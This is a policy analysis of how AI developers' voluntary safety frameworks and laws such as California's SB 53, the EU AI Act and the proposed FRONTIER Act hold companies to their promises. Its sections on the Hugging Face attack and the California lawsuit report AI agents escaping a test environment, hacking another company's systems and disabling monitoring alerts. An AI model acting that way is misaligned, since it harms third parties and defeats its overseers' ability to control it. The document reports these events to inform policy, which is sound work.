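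The argument about competitors has some force. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the public may face the same dangers with one fewer careful company. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well, and a pledge to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when they were close behind, which is the same time inconsistency as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

Anthropic added reporting when it removed the pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders. This resembles Lang and Schudy's experiment, in which people promised less when others could check their promises. Readers of the new reports will learn more about Anthropic's models than before,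 but they will have less to hold the company to.

Anthropic has also changed the policy often. By the end of May 2026, it had put eight versions into effect in under three years, four of them between late February and late May of that year. Most of the revisions were smaller than February's, and the company publishes marked-up copies of several, but someone relying on a yearly report could have missed three versions between reports.

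OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company would release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it replaced the four risk levels with two, "High" and "Critical", saying this would make the framework clearer and easier to apply. It also removed persuasion from the dangers it formally tracked, saying it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and its instructions for how models behave.

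The new framework also let OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can watch for these steps, but OpenAI itself would judge whether each condition was met.

Neither company had changed its chief executive. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021. Sam Altman led OpenAI when it published both versions; the board had briefly dismissed him but reinstated him before the first appeared. These revisions therefore show leaders reconsidering their own promises under pressure, not successors reconsidering inherited ones. A new chief executive would face the same pressure from competitors without the embarrassment of going back on their own word, so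 successors seem unlikely to do better. They might do no worse, however, because a newcomer can be more cautious than a founder.

### The few who did inherit

At least three of the sixteen companies that made pledges to the White House later lost the chief executive who was in charge at the time. Suleyman left Inflection in March 2024, and Emad Mostaque resigned from Stability AI the same month. Alexandr Wang left Scale AI for Meta in June 2025, after the scoring had ended.

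All three companies scored 36.7%, as did Adobe and Palantir, whose chief executives had been in place for well over a decade. The scores therefore show no sign that new management made a difference at Inflection or Stability AI, but any effect would have been hard to detect because nobody scored either company before its leader left. None of the three was among the developers whose pledges mattered most.

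Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, when Larry Page was running Google. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained an agreement that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, and that an ethics board would oversee its use. Sundar Pichai took over from Page the following year. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 objecting to Google's contracts with armed forces. Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, while Pichai was still in charge. Two Google executives, including DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

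Journalists noticed within hours when the 2018 pledge disappeared, because it was public. The 2014 agreement was private, Google never named the members of the ethics board, and no law required anyone to report on either. Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence when the agreement stopped binding Google, or whether Page's successor ever decided to break it.

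## State and European laws that make AI developers report

Google could let its private 2014 agreement with DeepMind lapse without anyone outside the company knowing. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made that harder for the largest AI developers. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and give reasons when they change it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety.

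California's Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the law has no expiration date. A company that dislikes the law would struggle to get it repealed, but may not need to, because the company itself writes the promise that the law enforces.

### Which companies must comply

Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to get that far:

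$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}}=10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx 116\ \text{days}.$$

Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

If a rich company buys a small laboratory outright, the laboratory takes on the heavier duties however little it earned itself, because the revenue of affiliates counts. The law is less clear about a buyer who takes only the model. Someone who only runs the model hasn't trained anything, but a buyer who trains it further probably counts as a developer, because the total includes the original training run.

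The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

### A promise the company writes itself

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its staff use.

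SB 53 lists the subjects a company must address but lets the company decide what to say about each. It doesn't set a danger threshold or ever require a company to hold a model back. A developer could cover outside testing by promising that two outside laboratories will test every model, or by promising only to "consider outside testing where appropriate".

Once the framework is public, though, the company must comply with it, which was not required under the voluntary frameworks. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer the second developer's wording, because a promise to consider something is very hard to break.

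The company must review its framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification, and the company can act on the change immediately, so this is a notification rule rather than a report-and-wait rule. The act doesn't define "material", and it doesn't require the company to show the old wording beside the new. A reader who didn't save the earlier version may struggle to tell what was removed.

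A company can sometimes relax a safeguard without changing the text of its framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, has an exception that allows this in response to rivals' releases. Using the exception isn't a modification, so SB 53's rule on justifying changes wouldn't apply. OpenAI promises to announce any use of the exception, but it could rewrite that promise too.

A company can also put its boldest promises in a document other than the one the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The older policy contained the pledge to pause training, which Anthropic dropped two months later. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to justify dropping the pledge, though the company did explain its decision.

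### What the company must disclose

Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders took part, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. Developers can put all this in the "system card", the technical document they already publish with most new models.

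The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a sufficient likelihood that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

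A large developer doesn't need to publish a report on models it uses only internally. Instead, it sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from these models. The summary is due every three months, but the developer, unlike the minister in the bridge example, can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office in writing.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

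Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not mislead about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the full version for five years, during which a new attorney general may take office and want to see it.

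Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which takes in about $1.4 million a day.

Employees may be a better safeguard than the fines. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. These employees usually stay when a new chief executive arrives, and they know what the old framework meant in practice. But the protection doesn't cover all staff, so someone in sales who hears about a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

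### What reaches the Legislature

State officials must send the Legislature yearly reports beginning in January 2027. Very little of what the companies produce will be in them.

| What the law requires or protects | Who receives it | What state officials send to the Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with reasons for changes | The public | Nothing required |
| Report on a newly released model | The public | Nothing required |
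| Risk summary for models used internally | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Nothing required |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly report with anonymous, combined information |
| Employee's warning to the state | Attorney general | A yearly report with anonymous, combined information |

Officials may also choose to pass individual incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause that gives them this choice doesn't mention the quarterly risk summaries.

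Combined figures can hide a rise in incidents at one company. Suppose three developers report 14 incidents in one year, two of them at Company A. The next year they report 12, nine of them at Company A, which has a new chief executive and has cut its monitoring team. Legislators who saw only the totals would know that incidents had fallen by two, but not that Company A's had more than quadrupled while the other two developers' had dropped from 12 to 3.

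Anonymity is useful because a company may report more candidly if it doesn't expect to be named in a legislative hearing, and because details of a security failure can help the next attacker. But the reports won't help a legislator find out whether a particular company has kept its word, and they don't have to mention frameworks. The Department of Technology will also advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the act's definitions, which could bring more companies under the act or remove some from it.

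Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor's officials will run the Office of Emergency Services for nearly all future reporting and will decide how much it sends beyond the required minimum.

### A new chief executive drops a test

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for six weeks before staff may use it. A new chief executive wants to end the tests, which delay four models a year.

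The company can't simply delete the passage, because the framework has to describe its use of outside assessors. The new chief executive replaces it with a sentence saying that the company will use them "where appropriate" and approves the change on 1 March. Staff start using an untested model on 2 March. The company publishes the new framework on 31 March and explains that its rivals don't wait six weeks. Until then its website shows the old promise, and a court might have to decide which version the company was obliged to follow. If anyone at the company says in the meantime that the tests are continuing, that is probably a false statement under the act. Otherwise the new chief executive seems to have complied with SB 53.

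The earlier model of a successor's choices shows why rewriting is so attractive. Suppose an exposed breach of the framework would cost the company $60 million in lost customers and staff, and that a rewrite would anger people half as much. Before SB 53, there was a 40% chance that anyone important noticed either. The duty to publish a justification raises the chance that they notice a rewrite to 90%. The protection for employees raises the chance that they discover a secret breach to 50%, and each of the four untested models would then bring the maximum fine. All these figures are invented. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

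| Way out | Before SB 53 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the tests secretly | $0.4\times60=24$ | $0.5\times(60+4)=32$ |
| Skip the tests and admit it | $0.9\times60=54$ | $0.9\times60+4=58$ |
| Rewrite the framework | $0.4\times30=12$ | $0.9\times30=27$ |

Rewriting is the cheapest way out of the promise in both columns, but SB 53 has more than doubled its cost. If ending the tests would save $20 million, the new chief executive would have ended them before the law but keeps them now. The law doesn't change the decision if the saving is $40 million, because the chief executive would end the tests with or without it.

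Larger fines wouldn't change this. At $10 million per violation, secretly skipping the tests would cost a company 50, and rewriting the promise would still cost 27. The cost of escaping the promise comes mostly from having to explain the change in public, and a good explanation lowers it. If readers accept the point about rivals and the rewrite angers them only a third as much, the cost falls to 9.

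### OpenAI reads its own rule

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect and concerned the meaning of OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as its first with "High" cybersecurity risk. It didn't apply extra safeguards to stop the model from deceiving the company or undermining its work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required those safeguards at that risk level.

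OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that those safeguards were needed only for a High-risk model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Both readings may have been possible, but OpenAI had written the rule, decided what it meant, and tested whether the model met the condition. Its good faith might not have protected it in court, since the act's good-faith exception covers what a company says, not whether it follows its framework. But a watchdog can't bring that case, and no public enforcement action is known to have followed.

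The dispute also suggests that new managers could interpret an inherited promise more narrowly. This would be easier than rewriting it, because they would have no modification to publish or justify. Careful drafting would leave less room for this, but the company writes the promise itself.

### An attack that fell outside the law

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

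Pho found in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the state took the view that the event didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, although many people would expect a law on frontier AI to cover it.

The statute's definitions make that conclusion understandable. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act sets the threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the Hugging Face attack.

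Another of the act's definitions of an incident is more open to dispute. It covers a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The July test was meant to measure hacking ability, so that exclusion might not have applied, but officials could still doubt that the agents had deceived OpenAI or that the attack showed a large enough increase in risk.

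A later discovery may come closer to this definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring itself, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did so deceptively, during ordinary work, and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI would have owed California a report within 15 days. The public can't check whether it filed one, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law.

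The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered more. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of very serious harm. It would also have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement that the company had complied. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

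The Hugging Face attack became public without SB 53, because the victim noticed it and both companies disclosed it. A reporting law would be more useful for incidents that no victim can publicize, but those are even less likely to meet a threshold based on deaths and billions of dollars.

### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack and other incidents. The heading of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, starting at section 17200) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances. It doesn't cite SB 53's rules for developers, which start at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code.

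SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can use it to sue over a breach of another statute. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the claim in detail as being about misleading safety statements and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and does not mention SB 53. So California's first lawsuit over an AI developer's loss of control rests mainly on laws that existed long before frontier models.

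The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its published framework, failing to comply with them would also violate SB 53.

One likely reason for choosing the older laws is that they offer stronger remedies. SB 53's rules for developers provide only for fines. Under the other two, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines under the Unfair Competition Law are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as a single violation, the total for both defendants would be

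$$80\times2\times\$2{,}500=\$400{,}000,$$

though the state could argue for a much higher count, for instance by including every customer whom OpenAI misled.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that this is the company's own count of lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The figure became public through an investigation and a lawsuit, neither of which depended on SB 53.

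Even a subpoena, a legal demand for information, did not get California all the information it wanted. The state complains that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which would weaken the protection SB 53 gives them.

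OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

If the state wins an order, it will probably bind OpenAI whoever runs the company, as the FTC's order continued to bind Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. A future chief executive could rewrite the safety framework but would have to ask the court to change the order. The case may also lead developers to promise less, because lawyers who see a company's public assurances quoted in a complaint will advise other clients to make fewer of them.

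### Collecting evidence is a different job from binding a company

Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) judge SB 53 by another standard in *Trust but Verify*, a study written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and published six days before the lawsuit. They present the law as a way for policymakers to learn about AI risks before writing stricter rules. In their account, companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims.

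On that view, a company that publishes a weaker framework still gives the state useful information. If several developers drop the same safeguard under competitive pressure, legislators learn that they may need to require it, though this does little for people who rely on the safeguard in the meantime.

SB 53 also provides for less checking than the name "trust but verify" suggests. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to inspect a company, question its engineers or set minimum contents for a framework. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that further steps should follow the law, and think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

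They argue that early choices will shape how the state manages these risks for years. Officials have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how to sort the incident reports that come in. The level of detail matters most when a company's management changes, because if officials accept a vague framework now, it will hold a later chief executive to almost nothing.

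By the time the study appeared, one of its writers had joined the Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI. This suggests that the state, the companies and their outside critics are recruiting from a fairly small group, though it doesn't discredit the study.

### What an auditor or a regulator adds

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, and each has tried to fill one of its gaps.

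New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the job to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition of an incident. Repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. The office will assess large developers and publish a report every year. Legislators could learn more from these reports than from California's combined figures, if the office is willing to name companies.

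Illinois adds an independent audit. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, which neither the public nor most legislators could do. Suppose, in the example of the new chief executive, that an audit raises the chance of discovering a secret breach from 50% to 90%. The expected cost of secretly skipping the tests then rises from 32 to 57.6. Rewriting the framework still costs 27, so the chief executive still rewrites it to drop the tests, and the auditor confirms that the company is following its new policy. Auditors would do more to protect an inherited promise if they also compared each framework with the previous one and published what the company had removed. How much audits help also depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

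The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that a company can't remove by editing its own framework. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce their "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, as in California, but they must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting or changing it, and keep a record of how and why each version changed. Under the code, a company should report certain events within days, including cyberattacks involving a model. An attack like the one in July fits that description much better than SB 53's.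 However, the European rules apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI hadn't released one of the two models involved.

Meta refused to sign the code, and a later management at any company that did sign could withdraw from it. The company would still have the duties in the act and would have to show that it meets them some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and, in serious cases, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

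In Europe, a new chief executive who drops an old test therefore has to persuade a regulator that the company is still controlling the risk without it. That is harder than publishing a paragraph about competitors, provided the regulator has the staff and political support to refuse. The Commission changes every five years, and a later one may be less willing to refuse.

The public and its representatives may learn less under the European system than in California. Much of what companies send to the AI Office is confidential, and signatories publish summaries of their frameworks only where necessary. The Commission must report to the European Parliament every four years on how the act is working, not on which companies have weakened their safeguards.

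## Federal AI promises, and what Congress could require

California's law holds a company to the framework it writes for itself. The largest American developers have also made safety promises to two presidents, Joe Biden in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2026. No federal law requires anyone to report whether the developers are keeping those promises.

### Biden's pledges, and the order that went further

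Seven companies made the first pledges to Biden's White House in July 2023. They promised, among other things, to test their models' security with outside help and to develop ways to detect AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that the pledges contained no explicit rules. Google and Salesforce later published accounts of their progress, though they might have done the same work without a pledge.

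That October Biden signed an executive order requiring companies with large models to tell the government about their safety measures. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* explains that the order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to impose this requirement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office.

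Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do this alone because Congress had never put the duty into a statute. The reports had also gone to the executive branch, which he now ran, so no congressional committee was expecting them.

Because the pledges were voluntary, Trump had nothing to revoke. Before he took office, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their pledges, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't mean they had dropped any pledges, but customers had no official document to check which ones still stood.

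### Trump's accord

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken out of their developers' control, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had also given pledges to Biden. The sixth was Elon Musk's xAI. Each company agreed to take four steps, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out:

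1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, including any tendency to hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outsider assess the same controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with either view. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes it as saying that,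 as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
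| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls, and held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last item is looser than the others, since the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting. They are also due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Outsiders will see whether a company has announced its process, but the published milestones don't require anyone to release an auditor's findings or a committee's conclusions.

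One company in the accord had already changed management briefly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who sat beside Trump at the September meeting, resigned on 12 November over a scandal unrelated to the accord, and the board reinstated him eleven days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Whoever ran Nvidia in between could have dropped the company's promise without telling anyone.

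### Could the FTC enforce it?

Some people argue that the accord has more force than it appears to have. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that publicly promises an independent audit and secretly skips it might face an FTC case. The Cato Institute favors this combination of voluntary rules and possible punishment because companies can adapt the rules as the technology changes.

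Cato also worries that the accord gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish AI companies with little justification. The accord doesn't establish who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects the company from prosecution, or what penalties it could face.

A company can also avoid deceiving its customers by announcing that it is leaving the accord, and the FTC might then have no case. If the FTC did catch a company lying and won a consent order, that order could bind later managers, as Twitter's bound Elon Musk. But the president chooses the FTC's commissioners, and a future commission might not want to investigate, or could use the vague promise to target unpopular companies.

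### What the bills would make companies report

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. As under California's SB 53, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, justify material changes, and summarize, normally every three months, the risks from models they use internally. They would send the summaries to the Commerce Department.

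The bill would fix several weaknesses in the California law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't satisfy the law with a promise to "consider" testing. Losing control of a model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Fines for violations such as withholding a required report could reach $1 million a day.

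Anthropic has written a rival bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the bill's main terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Developer tells Commerce within 72 hours | Developer tells Commerce |
| Outside review | Yearly audit of large developers; the very largest also get an assessment at least every six months | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with Commerce |
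| A reviewer finds an imminent danger | Reviewer tells Commerce within 72 hours | Reviewer tells Commerce within 72 hours |
| Who can halt a dangerous model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| State laws on the same subjects | Blocked | Some blocked |

Under both bills, most of the information would go to the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress a yearly report from 2028 with anonymous, combined information about incidents, much like the one California's legislators will receive. Congress would learn more about emergency orders, because the commerce secretary would have to send several committees a copy of each one within three days.

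A third proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, provides for notice to congressional leaders within 48 hours. They could then question a company while the incident was still recent. But leaders who support the president could ignore the notice, and if it stayed confidential, nobody outside Congress could object.

### How the bill treats successors

The FRONTIER Act deals with new owners better than most reporting laws do. An emergency order would bind a developer's "successors and assigns", so a developer could not escape it by selling the model. The order would also normally cover later models built from the restricted one. Each large developer would have to register with the Commerce Department, name its main owners, and update the register by the date it transferred a frontier model, so a sale could not hide who controlled the model.

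The bill is weaker against a new government. Emergency orders end after 90 days unless the secretary makes a fresh finding of danger, so a new secretary could end one by doing nothing, much as a president could let the Iran waivers run out. The secretary would have to tell Congress why, but only afterwards. The time limit is reasonable because a government shouldn't be able to shut down a company's product indefinitely on old evidence.

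A later administration could also remove companies from the law without repealing it, because the under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them would require a public rulemaking and at least 180 days' notice, and the new thresholds would still have to cover developers whose work poses catastrophic risks. That would still be far easier than passing a bill through Congress.

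Enforcement is better protected. State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal law even if a lenient Justice Department ignored a violation. If the department filed its own case, though, the states would have to wait, and a weak settlement might end the matter for everyone.

A new chief executive could still drop a safeguard that the federal minimum didn't require. As under SB 53, the company could change its framework and publish the reasons up to 30 days later.

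### Preemption: a ceiling or a floor

The FRONTIER Act, if passed as introduced, would also block much of the state reporting described in the previous section. States could no longer place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier law as examples of the kind of law this provision targets.

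Supporters want companies to follow one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters contrasts uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The group claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

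Trump has tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president can't eliminate state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The next president could also revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Companies that want lasting relief from state laws therefore need a statute, just as people who want lasting safety duties do.

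Trahan has since changed her mind about blocking stronger state laws. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version of the bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors, as Lau and colleagues report.

A floor would matter a good deal after a change of government, because a new administration in Washington can't repeal a California law. Suppose a federal duty has a 60% chance of surviving the next change of president, and a similar California duty has a 70% chance of lasting as long. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

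$$1-(0.4\times0.3)=0.88.$$

With a federal ceiling, only the 60% chance remains. The real benefit of having both a federal and a state law would be smaller, because the same companies lobby in Washington and Sacramento, but two laws would still be harder to remove than one.

Courts might struggle to decide which law is "more protective". California's deadline for reporting an incident is weaker, at 15 days against 72 hours in the federal bill. But California bans any materially misleading statement by a large developer about whether it is following its framework. The federal bill penalizes falsehoods only in particular documents, such as reports on new models and the reports that the very largest developers send to Commerce after an assessment. A judge who compared the two laws clause by clause would keep California's rule on misleading statements, but one who compared them as a whole might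 not.

States would keep some powers even under a ceiling. The bill protects laws that apply to everyone, so California could probably still bring cases like its lawsuit against OpenAI. States could also regulate businesses that merely use AI, protect children, and set conditions for what their own agencies buy. But they would lose the routine reporting that can reveal a problem before anyone has a reason to sue.

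### What the three-year limit would do

The FRONTIER Act's ban on state duties has no end date. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models. That block would have ended three years after the act became law unless Congress renewed it.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called even temporary preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it. They included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill had died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

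If Congress had passed that draft in July 2027, states would have regained their powers in July 2030, under the president elected in 2028. Congress could have returned those powers by doing nothing, just as it can let a reporting duty lapse.

Much depends on whether the federal reporting duties would have expired along with preemption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives an end date only for preemption, so federal reporting would have continued and states could have added to it. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and audit duties would expire as well. Companies would then have been subject to no federal reporting law, only to whatever state laws had survived three years without enforcement. States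 might have kept their statutes, but they would probably have had to hire officials and rebuild their reporting systems.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the start of December, Trahan was still rewriting the bill and had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before the new members take their seats in January, the bill dies and its supporters have to introduce it again.

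Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That gives them control of the agenda, but they would need at least four Republican senators to reach the sixty votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump would take about 290 votes in the House, where they are 31 short, and 67 in the Senate, where they are 11 short.

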